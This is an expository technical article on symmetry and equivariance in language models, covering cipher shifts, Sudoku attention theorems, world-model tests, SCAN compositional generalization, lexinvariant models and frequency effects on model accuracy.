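| Shifting every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet | Its letters shift too | The reader knows the cipher |

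A bound variable only marks a place in a formula, so its name makes no difference. Swapping two such names is safer than replacing one with the other. If we replace x with y in "for every x there is a y greater than x" and leave the existing y alone, the formula becomes "for every y there is a y greater than y", which is false.

Hong and colleagues prove that the Sudoku board's symmetry is exact. Turning or reflecting the board maps each row to a row or column and each 3×3 box to a box, so it also maps the valid solutions of the original board exactly onto those of the new board. If the original clues force a digit in one cell, the new clues force the same digit in the corresponding cell. Hong and colleagues' rewrites of code and mathematics problems do not form a group, so they compare individual pairs of original and rewritten problems, after checking that each pair is valid.

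The 26 letter shifts form a group that works like the shifts of a ring of numbers. They lose no information, but people rarely write in cipher, so the shifts are symmetries of the task but not of the data. Training on ordinary text therefore does little to make a model learn them.

### No small changes

We can rotate an image by a tenth of a degree, but we can only change a token by replacing it with another. A family of transformations that starts with doing nothing and varies continuously can therefore never change a token, because that would require a jump. The Lie derivative from the section on measurement would be zero for every language model, so we would learn nothing from it.

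Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers, and the model can still process the embedding if we change those numbers slightly. But a point halfway between the embeddings of "now" and "not" does not correspond to any word. A sentence containing it has no meaning, so there is no correct answer to compare with the model's output.

Changing one letter can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as in "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved". In images, nearby inputs usually have the same label, which is why closely spaced rotations helped Perin and Deny's networks recognise a digit in a pose missing from its training examples. Exchanging two names in a text, however, has no intermediate stages between which a model could interpolate.

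### Tokens can hide a simple exchange

A simple change to the words of a text may change its tokens in a complicated way. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has a single token for "Anna" but needs three for "Anneliese". Replacing "Anna" with "Anneliese" then makes the sequence two tokens longer and moves every later token to a new position.

Tokenization complicates the comparison of outputs. If "Anna" and "Ben" are single tokens, an equivariant model swaps their next-token probabilities when we swap the names in the prompt. But if "Anneliese" is split into three tokens, its probability is the product of three probabilities, and other names may start with the same first token. We therefore have to compare the probabilities of whole names.

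Ciphers cause more trouble because tokenizers usually have single tokens for common words but not for their enciphered forms. The word "hello" may be one token, while its shifted form "khoor" may be several. The model must then process a longer sequence of unfamiliar pieces, and a failure could come from this difficulty rather than from a lack of equivariance. For name swaps, choosing names with the same number of tokens removes part of the problem, but ciphers have no such remedy.

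### A Sudoku board written as a line

A language model reads a board as a line of tokens. If we write the board row by row and count from zero, the cell in row r and column c has position 9r + c. The cell to its right is one position later, and the cell below it is nine positions later. A quarter-turn of the board swaps these two kinds of neighbour, but nothing in the line of tokens shows that they are equivalent.

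Hong and colleagues also prove a theorem that describes the consequences for attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions, and a higher score lets more information pass. In many models, position affects the score only through the offset, the second position minus the first. A 9×9 board has 161 possible offsets, from −80 to 80. If such a layer is exactly equivariant to all eight turns and reflections of the board, it can distinguish only three classes of offset:

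- zero
- even numbers other than zero
- odd numbers

Two requirements lead to this result. Pairs of cells that a turn or reflection maps to each other must have the same scoring rule. Pairs with the same offset must also share a rule, because the layer has no other information about position. Combining these requirements links offsets that seem unrelated. For example, an offset of 1 connects a cell to its right-hand neighbour, but it also connects the last cell of one row to the first cell of the next. The second case starts a chain from 1 to 3:

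| Offset | A move with this offset | The move after a turn or reflection | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 down, 8 left | 8 down, 1 left | 71 |
| 71 | 7 down, 8 right | 7 up, 8 right | −55 |
| −55 | 6 up, 1 left | 1 down, 6 left | 3 |

Similar chains connect all the odd offsets, and others connect all the even ones except zero. No chain connects an odd offset to an even one on this board. A move of x rows and y columns has offset 9x + y, which is odd exactly when x + y is odd. Turns and reflections only swap x and y or change their signs, so they never change whether x + y is odd. On boards with an even number of rows, the odd and even classes merge, leaving two classes, zero and all other offsets.

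Attention converts each cell's scores into weights. Adding the same constant to all of a cell's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so equal weights alone don't prove that the scores are equal. But the offset from a cell to itself is zero before and after a turn, so the score for that offset can't change. The constant must therefore be zero, and the scores are equal.

If we coloured the board like a chessboard, a layer that meets the condition could detect only whether two cells are the same, different but of one colour, or of opposite colours. It could not distinguish a neighbour from a distant cell of the neighbour's colour. Most of this information is lost because the board is written as a line. A layer that received the row and column distances separately could distinguish 45 classes, one for each unordered pair of distances from 0 to 8, and still be exactly symmetric.

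Rotary position embedding, a standard way to encode position, violates the condition because it gives different scoring rules to the offsets 1 and 9, which are both odd. It therefore can't guarantee the symmetry. The theorem covers a single attention layer in which every cell can attend to every other and the turn moves the features without changing them. Later layers may still make the whole model equivariant, but the model has to learn this. Many language models allow attention only to earlier tokens, which breaks the symmetry more directly because a half-turn reverses the order of all the cells.

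### Grammar rules in place of groups

A rule without an inverse can still relate one output of a model to another. Petrache and Trivedi propose generalized grammar rules for tasks that convert one string into another. Such a rule builds the output for a whole string from the outputs for its parts:

T(A) = B₀ T(A₁) B₁ … T(Aₖ) Bₖ.

Here T is the conversion, A and A₁ to Aₖ are patterns that may contain variables, and B₀ to Bₖ are fixed pieces of output. None of the patterns on the right may be longer than A. Two rules of this kind apply to a toy task that converts commands into actions:

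T(x AND y) = T(x) T(y)

T(x AFTER y) = T(y) T(x)

Replacing AND with AFTER in a command changes the order of the output. "RUN LEFT AND WALK" becomes LTURN RUN WALK, while "RUN LEFT AFTER WALK" becomes WALK LTURN RUN. In 2019, Gordon and colleagues built a network that was equivariant to exchanging words, and they noted that it could not handle this case. If replacing AND with AFTER always amounted to relabelling the words of the output, RUN would have to become LTURN in this example. But "WALK AND RUN" gives WALK RUN and "WALK AFTER RUN" gives RUN WALK, so here RUN would have to become WALK, and no single relabelling can do both.

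Rules can also repeat part of their input. Petrache and Trivedi cite an invented language in which "zup" means a green dot and "blicket" doubles whatever comes before it, so "zup blicket" means two green dots. The rule is T(x blicket) = T(x) T(x), where T maps a phrase to its meaning.

Natural languages have exceptions, so Petrache and Trivedi define an error for rules that hold only approximately. They measure how far apart the two sides of a rule are by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. For a rule with one variable that can be any string, their formula reduces to

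error = Σ e^(−βℓ) × (average edit distance for strings of length ℓ),

where the sum runs over all lengths ℓ and β is a positive constant. Longer strings count less, and the sum is finite as long as the outputs grow no faster than some power of the input length. Like an equivariance error, it compares a model's outputs with each other, so we can compute an estimate without knowing the correct outputs.

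It also has a familiar weakness, which is that a program that returns nothing for every command satisfies the rules for AND, AFTER and "blicket". Excluding such a program requires rules for single words, such as T(WALK) = WALK. A greater difficulty is that we seldom know the rules outside toy tasks and programming languages. Petrache and Trivedi propose learning them from data, but their paper includes no experiments.

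### Prefixes that lead to the same state

Another replacement for groups keeps the division of inputs into classes but drops the transformations. Two beginnings of a sequence, called prefixes, are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. For example, in a city whose streets form a regular grid, the directions "east, north" and "north, east" bring a taxi to the same corner, so the same legal routes can follow either. Park and Choi (2026) recall the Myhill–Nerode theorem in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*. By this theorem, if a machine with a finite number of states can recognise a language, the classes of equivalent prefixes are the states of the smallest machine that can.

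Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into tests. A common earlier test checked only whether a model's next move was legal. They show how little this may mean with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows tall, a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes legal moves in more than 99% of states.

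Their compression test uses longer continuations. It takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The model passes if every token in these continuations also has a probability above 0.01 after the other prefix. The Connect Four model passes easily because it treats all prefixes alike. The distinction test therefore takes prefixes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after only that one prefix. Precision is the share of the continuations the model allows after only one prefix that are in fact legal after only that one. The Connect Four model has a recall of zero, just as a constant function passes tests of invariance but fails when answers have to differ.

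The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. One set of routes consisted of shortest paths, another of shortest paths computed with randomly varied street lengths, and a third of random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
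| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores matched how well the models handled detours. When a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time, the shortest-path model completed 8% of its routes legally, down from 99% without detours. The random-walk model still completed all of its routes. Its rate fell to 51% when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

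Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people, where a state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

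One bad continuation out of 30 is enough to fail the compression test. If failures were independent and equally likely everywhere, the random-walk model's score of 0.50 would correspond to a failure rate of about 2.3% per continuation. Lowering the probability threshold from 0.01 to one in a million raised the model's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11, because nearly every continuation counts as allowed at such a low threshold.

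### Later tests of state

Transformers have little need to summarise a prefix as a single state, because attention can look up earlier tokens whenever they become relevant. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a training objective in which the model also predicts its next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, its internal states contain everything in the prefix that matters for predicting later tokens. In their experiments, this objective gave more compact representations than next-token prediction alone.

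In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use states when they learn something new. They labelled every state 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned a model on a few examples. If the model generalises by state, its predictions should agree for prefixes that share a state and often differ for others. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for agreement within states and 0.62 for telling states apart, where 1 is perfect. The same network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal next moves as the true ones.

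In chess, such partial knowledge fails over several moves. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real games and asked for the resulting position. They then compared its answer with the true position by checking whether four-move sequences that were legal on one board were also legal on the other. The share of sequences that passed fell from about 0.6 for games cut off after 5 moves to about 0.015 for the longest games, cut off after 50. Counting correct squares can miss this problem, because a board that lacks only a king is more than 98% correct but its legal continuations make no sense.

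A model that groups inputs too coarsely may also apply a correction too broadly. Park and Choi taught language models a general arithmetic rule, then taught them an exception while repeating the earlier examples. The models often applied the rule to new cases, but learning the exception also changed answers that should have stayed the same.

### A faithful map that fails the test

A model that fails a test of state may still have the states. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the internal activity of the random-walk taxi model. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next move was usually to the destination, so it was using the map.

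Most of the variation among the map's more than 4,500 intersections lies in 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and noise can activate the wrong intersection. Many such mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations, much like the groups of Othello boards. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise made illegal moves less likely.

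Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test and found that both prefixes led to the correct internal position in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures came from the continuations, which took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers kept the prefixes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located both prefixes correctly 99.8% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the model makes errors in the continuation, rather than that it treats equivalent prefixes as different places.

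This explanation fits the random-walk model, which had already passed the distinction test. The models trained on shortest paths failed both tests, so they may have less of a map. Evidence from chess is also less favourable to internal maps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model (2026)* describes an adversary that chooses legal sequences of moves to make a chess model break the rules. Simple classifiers that read the board from the model's internal activity had only a limited causal connection with its predictions. To interpret a failed state test, we therefore need to know both whether the model represents the state and whether its predictions depend on that representation.

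## Exchanging words as a symmetry of language

Someone who knows the words "walk", "jump" and "twice" can carry out the command "jump twice" without having heard it before. Linguists call this compositional generalization. Gordon and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020) that it is a form of equivariance. Exchanging words of the same kind in a sentence also exchanges the corresponding parts of its meaning. Unlike most edits to a text, such exchanges have inverses and form a group.

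### From "walk twice" to "jump twice"

The main test of this proposal is SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. Its commands are like those of the toy task in the previous section. For example, a model has to translate "jump left after walk" into WALK LTURN JUMP. In the Add Jump version, the training commands combine the other verbs with modifiers such as "twice" and "left", but "jump" occurs only by itself, with the answer JUMP. The test commands combine "jump" with the modifiers.

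Let x be "walk twice", and let g exchange "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in actions. If a model is equivariant and has learned that f(x) is WALK WALK, then

f(jump twice) = f(gx) = g f(x) = g(WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

The same step works for every command with "walk" that the model gets right.

Gordon and colleagues built this property into a recurrent network, which reads a command word by word. They replaced each of its parts with an equivariant version, starting with the embeddings. In an ordinary network each verb has its own list of numbers, so training on "walk" does not change the list for "jump". Now suppose that the group shifts the four SCAN verbs in a ring, from "walk" to "look" to "run" to "jump" and back to "walk". An equivariant embedding can then use the same four weights for all of them:

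| Verb | Embedding |
|---|---|
| walk | (a, d, c, b) |
| look | (b, a, d, c) |
| run | (c, b, a, d) |
| jump | (d, c, b, a) |

Each list is a cyclic shift of the others, like the rows of four numbers in the first section. The later layers preserve these shifts, so shifting the verbs in a command shifts the scores of the four actions in the same way. Whatever the network learns about "walk" therefore also applies to "jump".

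The designers have to tell the network which words are verbs and which action belongs to each verb. With this information, a network that has learned to translate "walk" as WALK will translate "jump" as JUMP even if "jump" never occurs in training. Success on Add Jump therefore shows that the symmetry is enough for this kind of generalization, but not that a network can discover the symmetry by itself.

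### Exchanging each verb separately

This design connects only some of the commands that contain two verbs. Shifting the verbs in "walk after run" gives only "look after jump", "run after walk" and "jump after look", so the orbit contains four of the 16 commands of this form. Using all 24 permutations of the verbs would extend it to 12. Commands such as "walk after walk" would still be missing, because a permutation never turns two different words into the same word.

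White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, overcame this limit by dividing the work between two components. For each action, an aligner estimates which word of the command it comes from, and a translator converts that word into an action. The probability of a sequence of actions y is

p(y | x) = Π Σ p(a) p(yₘ | xₐ),

where the product runs over the actions yₘ and the sum over the positions a in the command. The probability p(a) comes from the aligner, which sees only the class of each word. It reads "walk left after run" as "verb, direction, after, verb", so exchanging verbs doesn't affect it. The translator handles one word at a time and is equivariant.

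Once the aligner is nearly certain where each action comes from, we can exchange each verb separately without changing the probability of the correct answer. White and Cotterell followed 16 commands of the same form during training. At first, the correct answers fell into four groups of four, with equal probabilities within each group. Later, all 16 had the same probability.

They compared the accuracy of their network with that of earlier ones, including Liu and colleagues' 2020 network with an external memory. In the Around Right task, the training commands never combine "around" with "right", and the group exchanges "left" and "right". In the Length task, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in training.

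| Network | Add Jump | Around Right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| White and Cotterell | 100% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Exchanging words never makes a command longer, so the orbits of the training commands contain none of the longer commands in Length. Exchanges also don't cover replacing "and" with "after", as we saw in the previous section. Equivariance to word exchange therefore covers only new combinations of known words in known patterns, which is one part of compositional generalization. Liu and colleagues' network solved every version without a built-in group of exchanges, so building in the symmetry is not the only way to get these results.

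Baltaji and colleagues extended SCAN with the directions "up" and "down", which requires groups of up to eight exchanges. Ordinary recurrent networks fitted the training commands very well but failed on the new combinations. Group averaging and a little further training made these networks much more accurate.

### Lexical symmetry in the data

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) describes the same idea as a property of data, without requiring a special network. In this theory, an example is a complete case, such as a picture with a question and its answer. A lexicon assigns a type to every symbol and records which symbols correspond, such as the word "yellow" and the colour yellow in a picture. The data are compositional if these types and correspondences are enough to decide whether an example is correct.

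If a transformation replaces each symbol with one of the same type and preserves all correspondences, the transformed example is correct whenever the original is, because both have the same types and correspondences. Every such transformation is therefore a symmetry of the task, though the transformed example may be more or less frequent than the original.

The transformation has to exchange symbols, because replacing one with another can make the answer wrong. If a picture contains one yellow and one green object, the answer to "How many yellow objects?" is 1. If we exchange yellow and green in both the picture and the question, the answer is still 1. If we only change green to yellow, there are two yellow objects and the answer should be 2.

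Akyürek and Andreas used exchanges to generate extra training examples for a transformer, which they tested on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of questions about pictures of simple objects. A statistical method found which words corresponded to which parts of the pictures, so nobody had to supply the lexicon. In training, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two sets of colours are swapped.

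| Training data | All questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 73.3% | 71.0% |
| With substitutions | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| With exchanges | 85.9% | 80.1% |

The best earlier system had scored 78.8% on all questions. As the theory predicts, exchanges did clearly better than substitutions on counting. On COGS, where a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, both methods raised accuracy from 66% to 81%. Systems designed for such translation reached 98% or 99%, so word exchange again provided only part of the generalization needed.

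### Learning whether two symbols are the same

The actions for a SCAN command never depend on whether two of its words are the same, but some patterns in language do. For example, an English speaker may say "salad salad" to distinguish a typical lettuce salad from a fruit salad. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) proves that certain learners cannot extend such a pattern to new symbols. If people are told that AA, GG and LL are good words and that AG, LM and GL are bad, most say that YY is good and YZ is bad.

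Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to a word w after training on data D, and let τ be a transformation of words. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Transforming the training data leaves them unchanged: τ(D) = D.
2. Transforming both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

It follows that

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w),

so the learner rates w and τ(w) equally. Now let τ exchange Y and Z, but only in the second position of a word. The training words contain neither letter, so the first condition holds. Since τ turns YY into YZ, a learner that meets the second condition must rate them equally, and at least one of the ratings is wrong.

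Whether a neural network meets the second condition depends on how we encode the letters. In one-hot encoding, each position in a word has one input per letter, which is 1 for the letter that appears there and 0 for all others. The inputs for Y and Z in the second position are always 0 during training, so the examples do not affect their weights differently. A single trained network may still rate YY and YZ differently because of its random starting weights, but over many such starts the two ratings have the same distribution. The same is true if the letters' codes are random vectors at right angles to each other. If the codes overlap, Y shares inputs with letters that do occur in training, and the proof no longer applies.

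In experiments with 40 random trials, networks with one-hot or perpendicular codes did not recognise repetition in new letters. When each letter instead had a 26-bit code with three bits switched on, the networks on average rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, in recurrent networks.

These failures occur when a model has a symmetry that the task lacks. Exchanging Y and Z throughout a word is a symmetry of the task, because it turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY, but exchanging them in only one position is not. White and Cotterell's network can exchange each verb separately, which is harmless in SCAN but would be an incorrect equivariance here.

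### Language models without fixed word vectors

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, applied the exchange of symbols to whole texts. A language model is lexinvariant if

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ))

for every text and every permutation π of the vocabulary. If the tokens are letters, the model must assign the same probability to "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke", which have the same pattern of repetitions. Its next-token predictions are then equivariant.

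To build such a model, Huang and colleagues replaced the embedding table of a transformer with random vectors. A token keeps the same vector throughout a text, and each new text uses new vectors. The final scoring step uses the same vectors as the input. Averaged over all random choices, the model is exactly lexinvariant, even before training. The impossibility proof for YY and YZ does not apply to this training, because any vector may occur in any text. Exchanging two vectors at a single position would change the training data by removing repetitions.

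The model has to infer from context which symbol plays which role. Suppose a language has only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", and a relabelling may exchange the letters. After "aba", the model cannot distinguish the second text as written, which continues with "b", from the first with its letters exchanged, which continues with "a". If the fourth letter is "b", the text must be the second as written, and the model can predict the rest.

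Huang and colleagues prove that this works for any language if the text is long enough. The length needed for an average prediction error of ε grows roughly as d/ε⁴, where d is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128 characters and an error of 0.1, that is 1.28 million characters before constant and logarithmic factors, so the theorem guarantees little for short texts.

In practice, the model did well with much less context. Its performance is measured by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits needed to encode each token, so lower is better. With single characters as tokens and a context of 511 characters, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38 (about 1.76 bits per character), compared with 2.00 (1 bit per character) for a standard model of the same size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, most of them parts of words, the gap closed much more slowly,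 because few tokens occur more than once in such a short text.

A small network trained to read the model's internal activity identified the original letters of an enciphered text with an average precision of 99.6% by the end of the text. In one text, "z" replaced "b", so a man was "carrying a zat". The network's predictions for "z" at first favoured b, c, h and m, then settled on b as the model read more of the text.

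The lexinvariant models were also better at applying rules given in the text. For example, after "A→2 C→4 G→5 C→" the answer should be 4. On such tasks, a character-level lexinvariant model was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the standard model.

These results show that patterns of repetition and co-occurrence contain most of the information needed to identify letters. The model still learns a great deal about English, because its weights encode how letters usually combine, and it lacks only fixed labels for them. Whole words are harder to identify, and the model cannot use a fact about a word until it has inferred the word's identity from the text. Huang and colleagues therefore consider full lexinvariance unsuitable for most practical tasks.

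### Relabelling tokens and the course of training

Token relabelling can also explain what standard transformers learn. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as completing "a b … a" with "b", the token that followed "a" earlier. The same rule completes "u v … u" with "v". Some tokens also have a usual partner that the model can memorise, such as "Turing" for "Alan". A relabelling is then admissible only if it keeps partners together.

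Musat and colleagues prove that this symmetry restricts training:

1. An admissible relabelling does not change how common each training sequence is.
2. If the weights treat tokens symmetrically, relabelling the input relabels the output and leaves the loss unchanged.
3. The average gradient is therefore symmetric too, and so are the weights after the next training step.

Symmetric weights between tokens depend only on whether two tokens are the same, partners or neither. Together with a similar symmetry of positions, this leaves 28 directions in which a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can change. In the experiments, learning was concentrated in four of these directions. Three form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The fourth recalls the memorised partner.

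The induction head works for any token, however we relabel the vocabulary, while the memorised partners work only under relabellings that keep them together. In training, the model memorised the partners first, which slowed the growth of the induction head. Musat and colleagues calculate that its gradient shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, where r is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and v is the share of common tokens that appear with something other than their usual partner. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. If both are zero, almost nothing drives the model to learn the general rule. Repeating the relevant pair in a text has the opposite effect and strengthens the gradient.

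The proof covers simplified transformers whose tokens have perpendicular vectors and whose weights start out symmetric. Randomly chosen starting weights are not symmetric, but in the experiments they moved towards the symmetric directions during training.

### Words that are only partly exchangeable

In SCAN, every command with "walk" is also a valid command with "jump". English has few pairs like this, as we saw earlier with "big" and "large". For example, we can walk a dog but not jump it. White and Cotterell acknowledge that having to specify the group makes equivariant networks hard to use outside artificial datasets. Akyürek and Andreas note that any data count as compositional if every word has its own type. But then no words can be exchanged, so lexical symmetry is useful only if many words share a type.

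One reply is that a partial lexicon is enough. Akyürek and Andreas exchange only words for which their method finds a type and a counterpart, and the network can still learn exceptions from the original examples, which stay in its training data. But their method gives two words the same type if they share even one context, or if a chain of such words connects them. It turned "The teacher hunted Emma" into "The bun hunted Emma". The new sentence still matches its logical formula, so it is a valid example for translation into logic, but it would be a misleading example for a language model because it makes an absurd sentence look as likely as a sensible one.

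We could also exchange related words together, as Musat and colleagues do with partners. If we exchange "Paris" and "Rome" in a text about capitals, we must also exchange "France" and "Italy". Each such requirement leaves fewer permutations in the group. Ten words have 3,628,800 permutations, but if the words form five pairs, only 3,840 permutations keep every pair together. Real words have so many associations that perhaps few exchanges preserve them all.

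A third option is to weaken the symmetry. Huang and colleagues trained a model with random vectors for only about 20% of the tokens in each text. On a varied set of language tasks, this method was 25% more likely to improve performance than to harm it.

A language model can also be made exactly equivariant to exchanging a few chosen words, though it then predicts text slightly less well. To reduce social bias, Baltaji and colleagues made GPT-2 equivariant to exchanging "man" with "woman", "Black" with "White" and "straight" with "gay". Averaging over all eight combinations of these exchanges raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 28.23 to 29.29, which is about 0.05 more bits per token. Some increase is expected because the words in each pair are not equally common in real text.

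## When an accurate model of text should break a symmetry

GPT-2 predicted text slightly worse after Baltaji and colleagues made it equivariant to swapping "man" and "woman", because writers do not use the two words equally often. An accurate model of text therefore has to break some symmetries. It may still have to respect the same symmetries when it answers a question, so we need to know whether a test involves symmetry in how often text occurs or in which answers are correct.

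### The world, the task and the text

Exchanging two words can be a symmetry in three senses:

- It is a symmetry of the world if true statements stay true. For example, exchanging "heads" and "tails" turns a true statement about the chances of a fair coin into another true statement.
- It is a symmetry of the task if correct answers stay correct when we exchange the words in both the question and the answer.
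- It is a symmetry of the text if every passage is exactly as common as its exchanged version.

Whether exchanging two words is a symmetry depends on what must stay the same. People may write "heads" more often than "tails", even though the two outcomes of a fair coin toss are equally likely. France and Brazil have different areas, but if a puzzle states made-up areas for both, we can exchange their names throughout without changing how to solve it.

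Next-token training rewards a model only for matching the text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. When 60% of the solutions followed one consistent system of errors, the models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. The models were unreliable at judging which solutions were correct, but they had correctly learned which were more common.

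### Two names, one of them rare

Suppose that "Anna" is 99 times as common in a corpus as "Odila", and that each name is a single token. If one of the two must follow "My friend's name is", the best predictor assigns 0.99 to "Anna" and 0.01 to "Odila", for an average loss of 0.08 bits. A model that treats the names alike assigns 0.5 to each and has a loss of 1 bit, so respecting the symmetry raises the average loss by 0.92 bits.

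Suppose the text is "Anna lent Odila a bicycle. The owner of the bicycle is". The passage determines the answer, so how common each name is no longer matters, and the best predictor is equivariant to swapping the names, like the predictor of the cyclists' turns. The same model should therefore break the symmetry when it predicts the words of the passage and respect it when it predicts the answer.

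This holds only if the passage contains enough information. After "Anna and Odila found a bicycle. It belonged to", a model still has to predict what the writer wrote next, and it may be right to favour the more common name. Writers must also answer correctly. If people make more mistakes about unfamiliar names, the best predictor of their text will reproduce those mistakes.

A real model also extracts information from a passage imperfectly. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it should then assign to a name:

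odds after reading = strength of the evidence × odds before reading.

A strength of 20 means that the evidence the model has extracted is 20 times as probable if this name is the right answer as if the other one is. If the model starts from odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "Anna", it assigns the right answer these probabilities:

| Strength of the evidence | When Anna is the owner | When Odila is the owner |
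|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.999 |

When the evidence is weak, the model answers "Anna" in both versions and so fails the exchange test, but it passes when the evidence is strong, even though its starting odds are just as unequal.

### Names that carry facts

Real names bring in facts the passage does not state. A good continuation of "Marie grew up in Paris. Her first language was probably" is "French". If we replace Paris with Rome, a good continuation is "Italian". Swapping the two city names does not change the word "French", so an exactly equivariant model that answers "French" for Paris would also have to answer "French" for Rome, which is wrong.

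A comparison of two countries shows more clearly how such a test can mislead. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, ask models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Exchanging the names changes only their order, and Brazil is the right answer both times. There are three strategies a model might use:

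| Strategy | Answer with France first | Answer with Brazil first | Equivariant to the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more common name | France | France | No |
| Pick the first name | France | Brazil | Yes |
| Pick the larger country | Brazil | Brazil | No |

The only equivariant strategy is the one that ignores everything about the two countries.

Chan and colleagues trained small models on natural text mixed with example comparisons. With the right number of examples, the models first relied on frequency, then on position, and finally on area. The models would therefore have scored best on an exchange test in the middle of training, before they could do the task. Larger models trained without added examples went through the phases in the same order, but those with 1 and 7 billion parameters never progressed beyond relying on position, while those with 13 and 32 billion learned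 to compare areas.

We can test whether a model follows the information in a passage by making up countries and stating their areas in the passage. Some groups of real words, such as the months, do have a symmetry in their statistics, which a later section covers.

### Rare text and deterministic tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used Bayes' rule to predict that a language model's accuracy would depend on the probability of the text it has to produce, even when a fixed rule determines the answer. In one task, models decoded shift ciphers, with 100 ordinary sentences for each of the 25 shifts. The prompts named the shift and gave an example.

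GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including only 2% with a shift of 2. The shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in a large collection of web text. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 needs no more counting than a shift of 3.

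Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rarer task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 80% | Sort them in ascending order | 82% |

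The last row is a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. Reversing an order therefore does not seem hard in itself.

GPT-4's accuracy depended on the probability of the answer even when the task stayed the same. When each letter was shifted by 13 places, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with unusual words in scrambled order. Its mistakes often replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, so a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode at all, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts this because when the evidence is very weak, the answer depends mostly on the prior probabilities.

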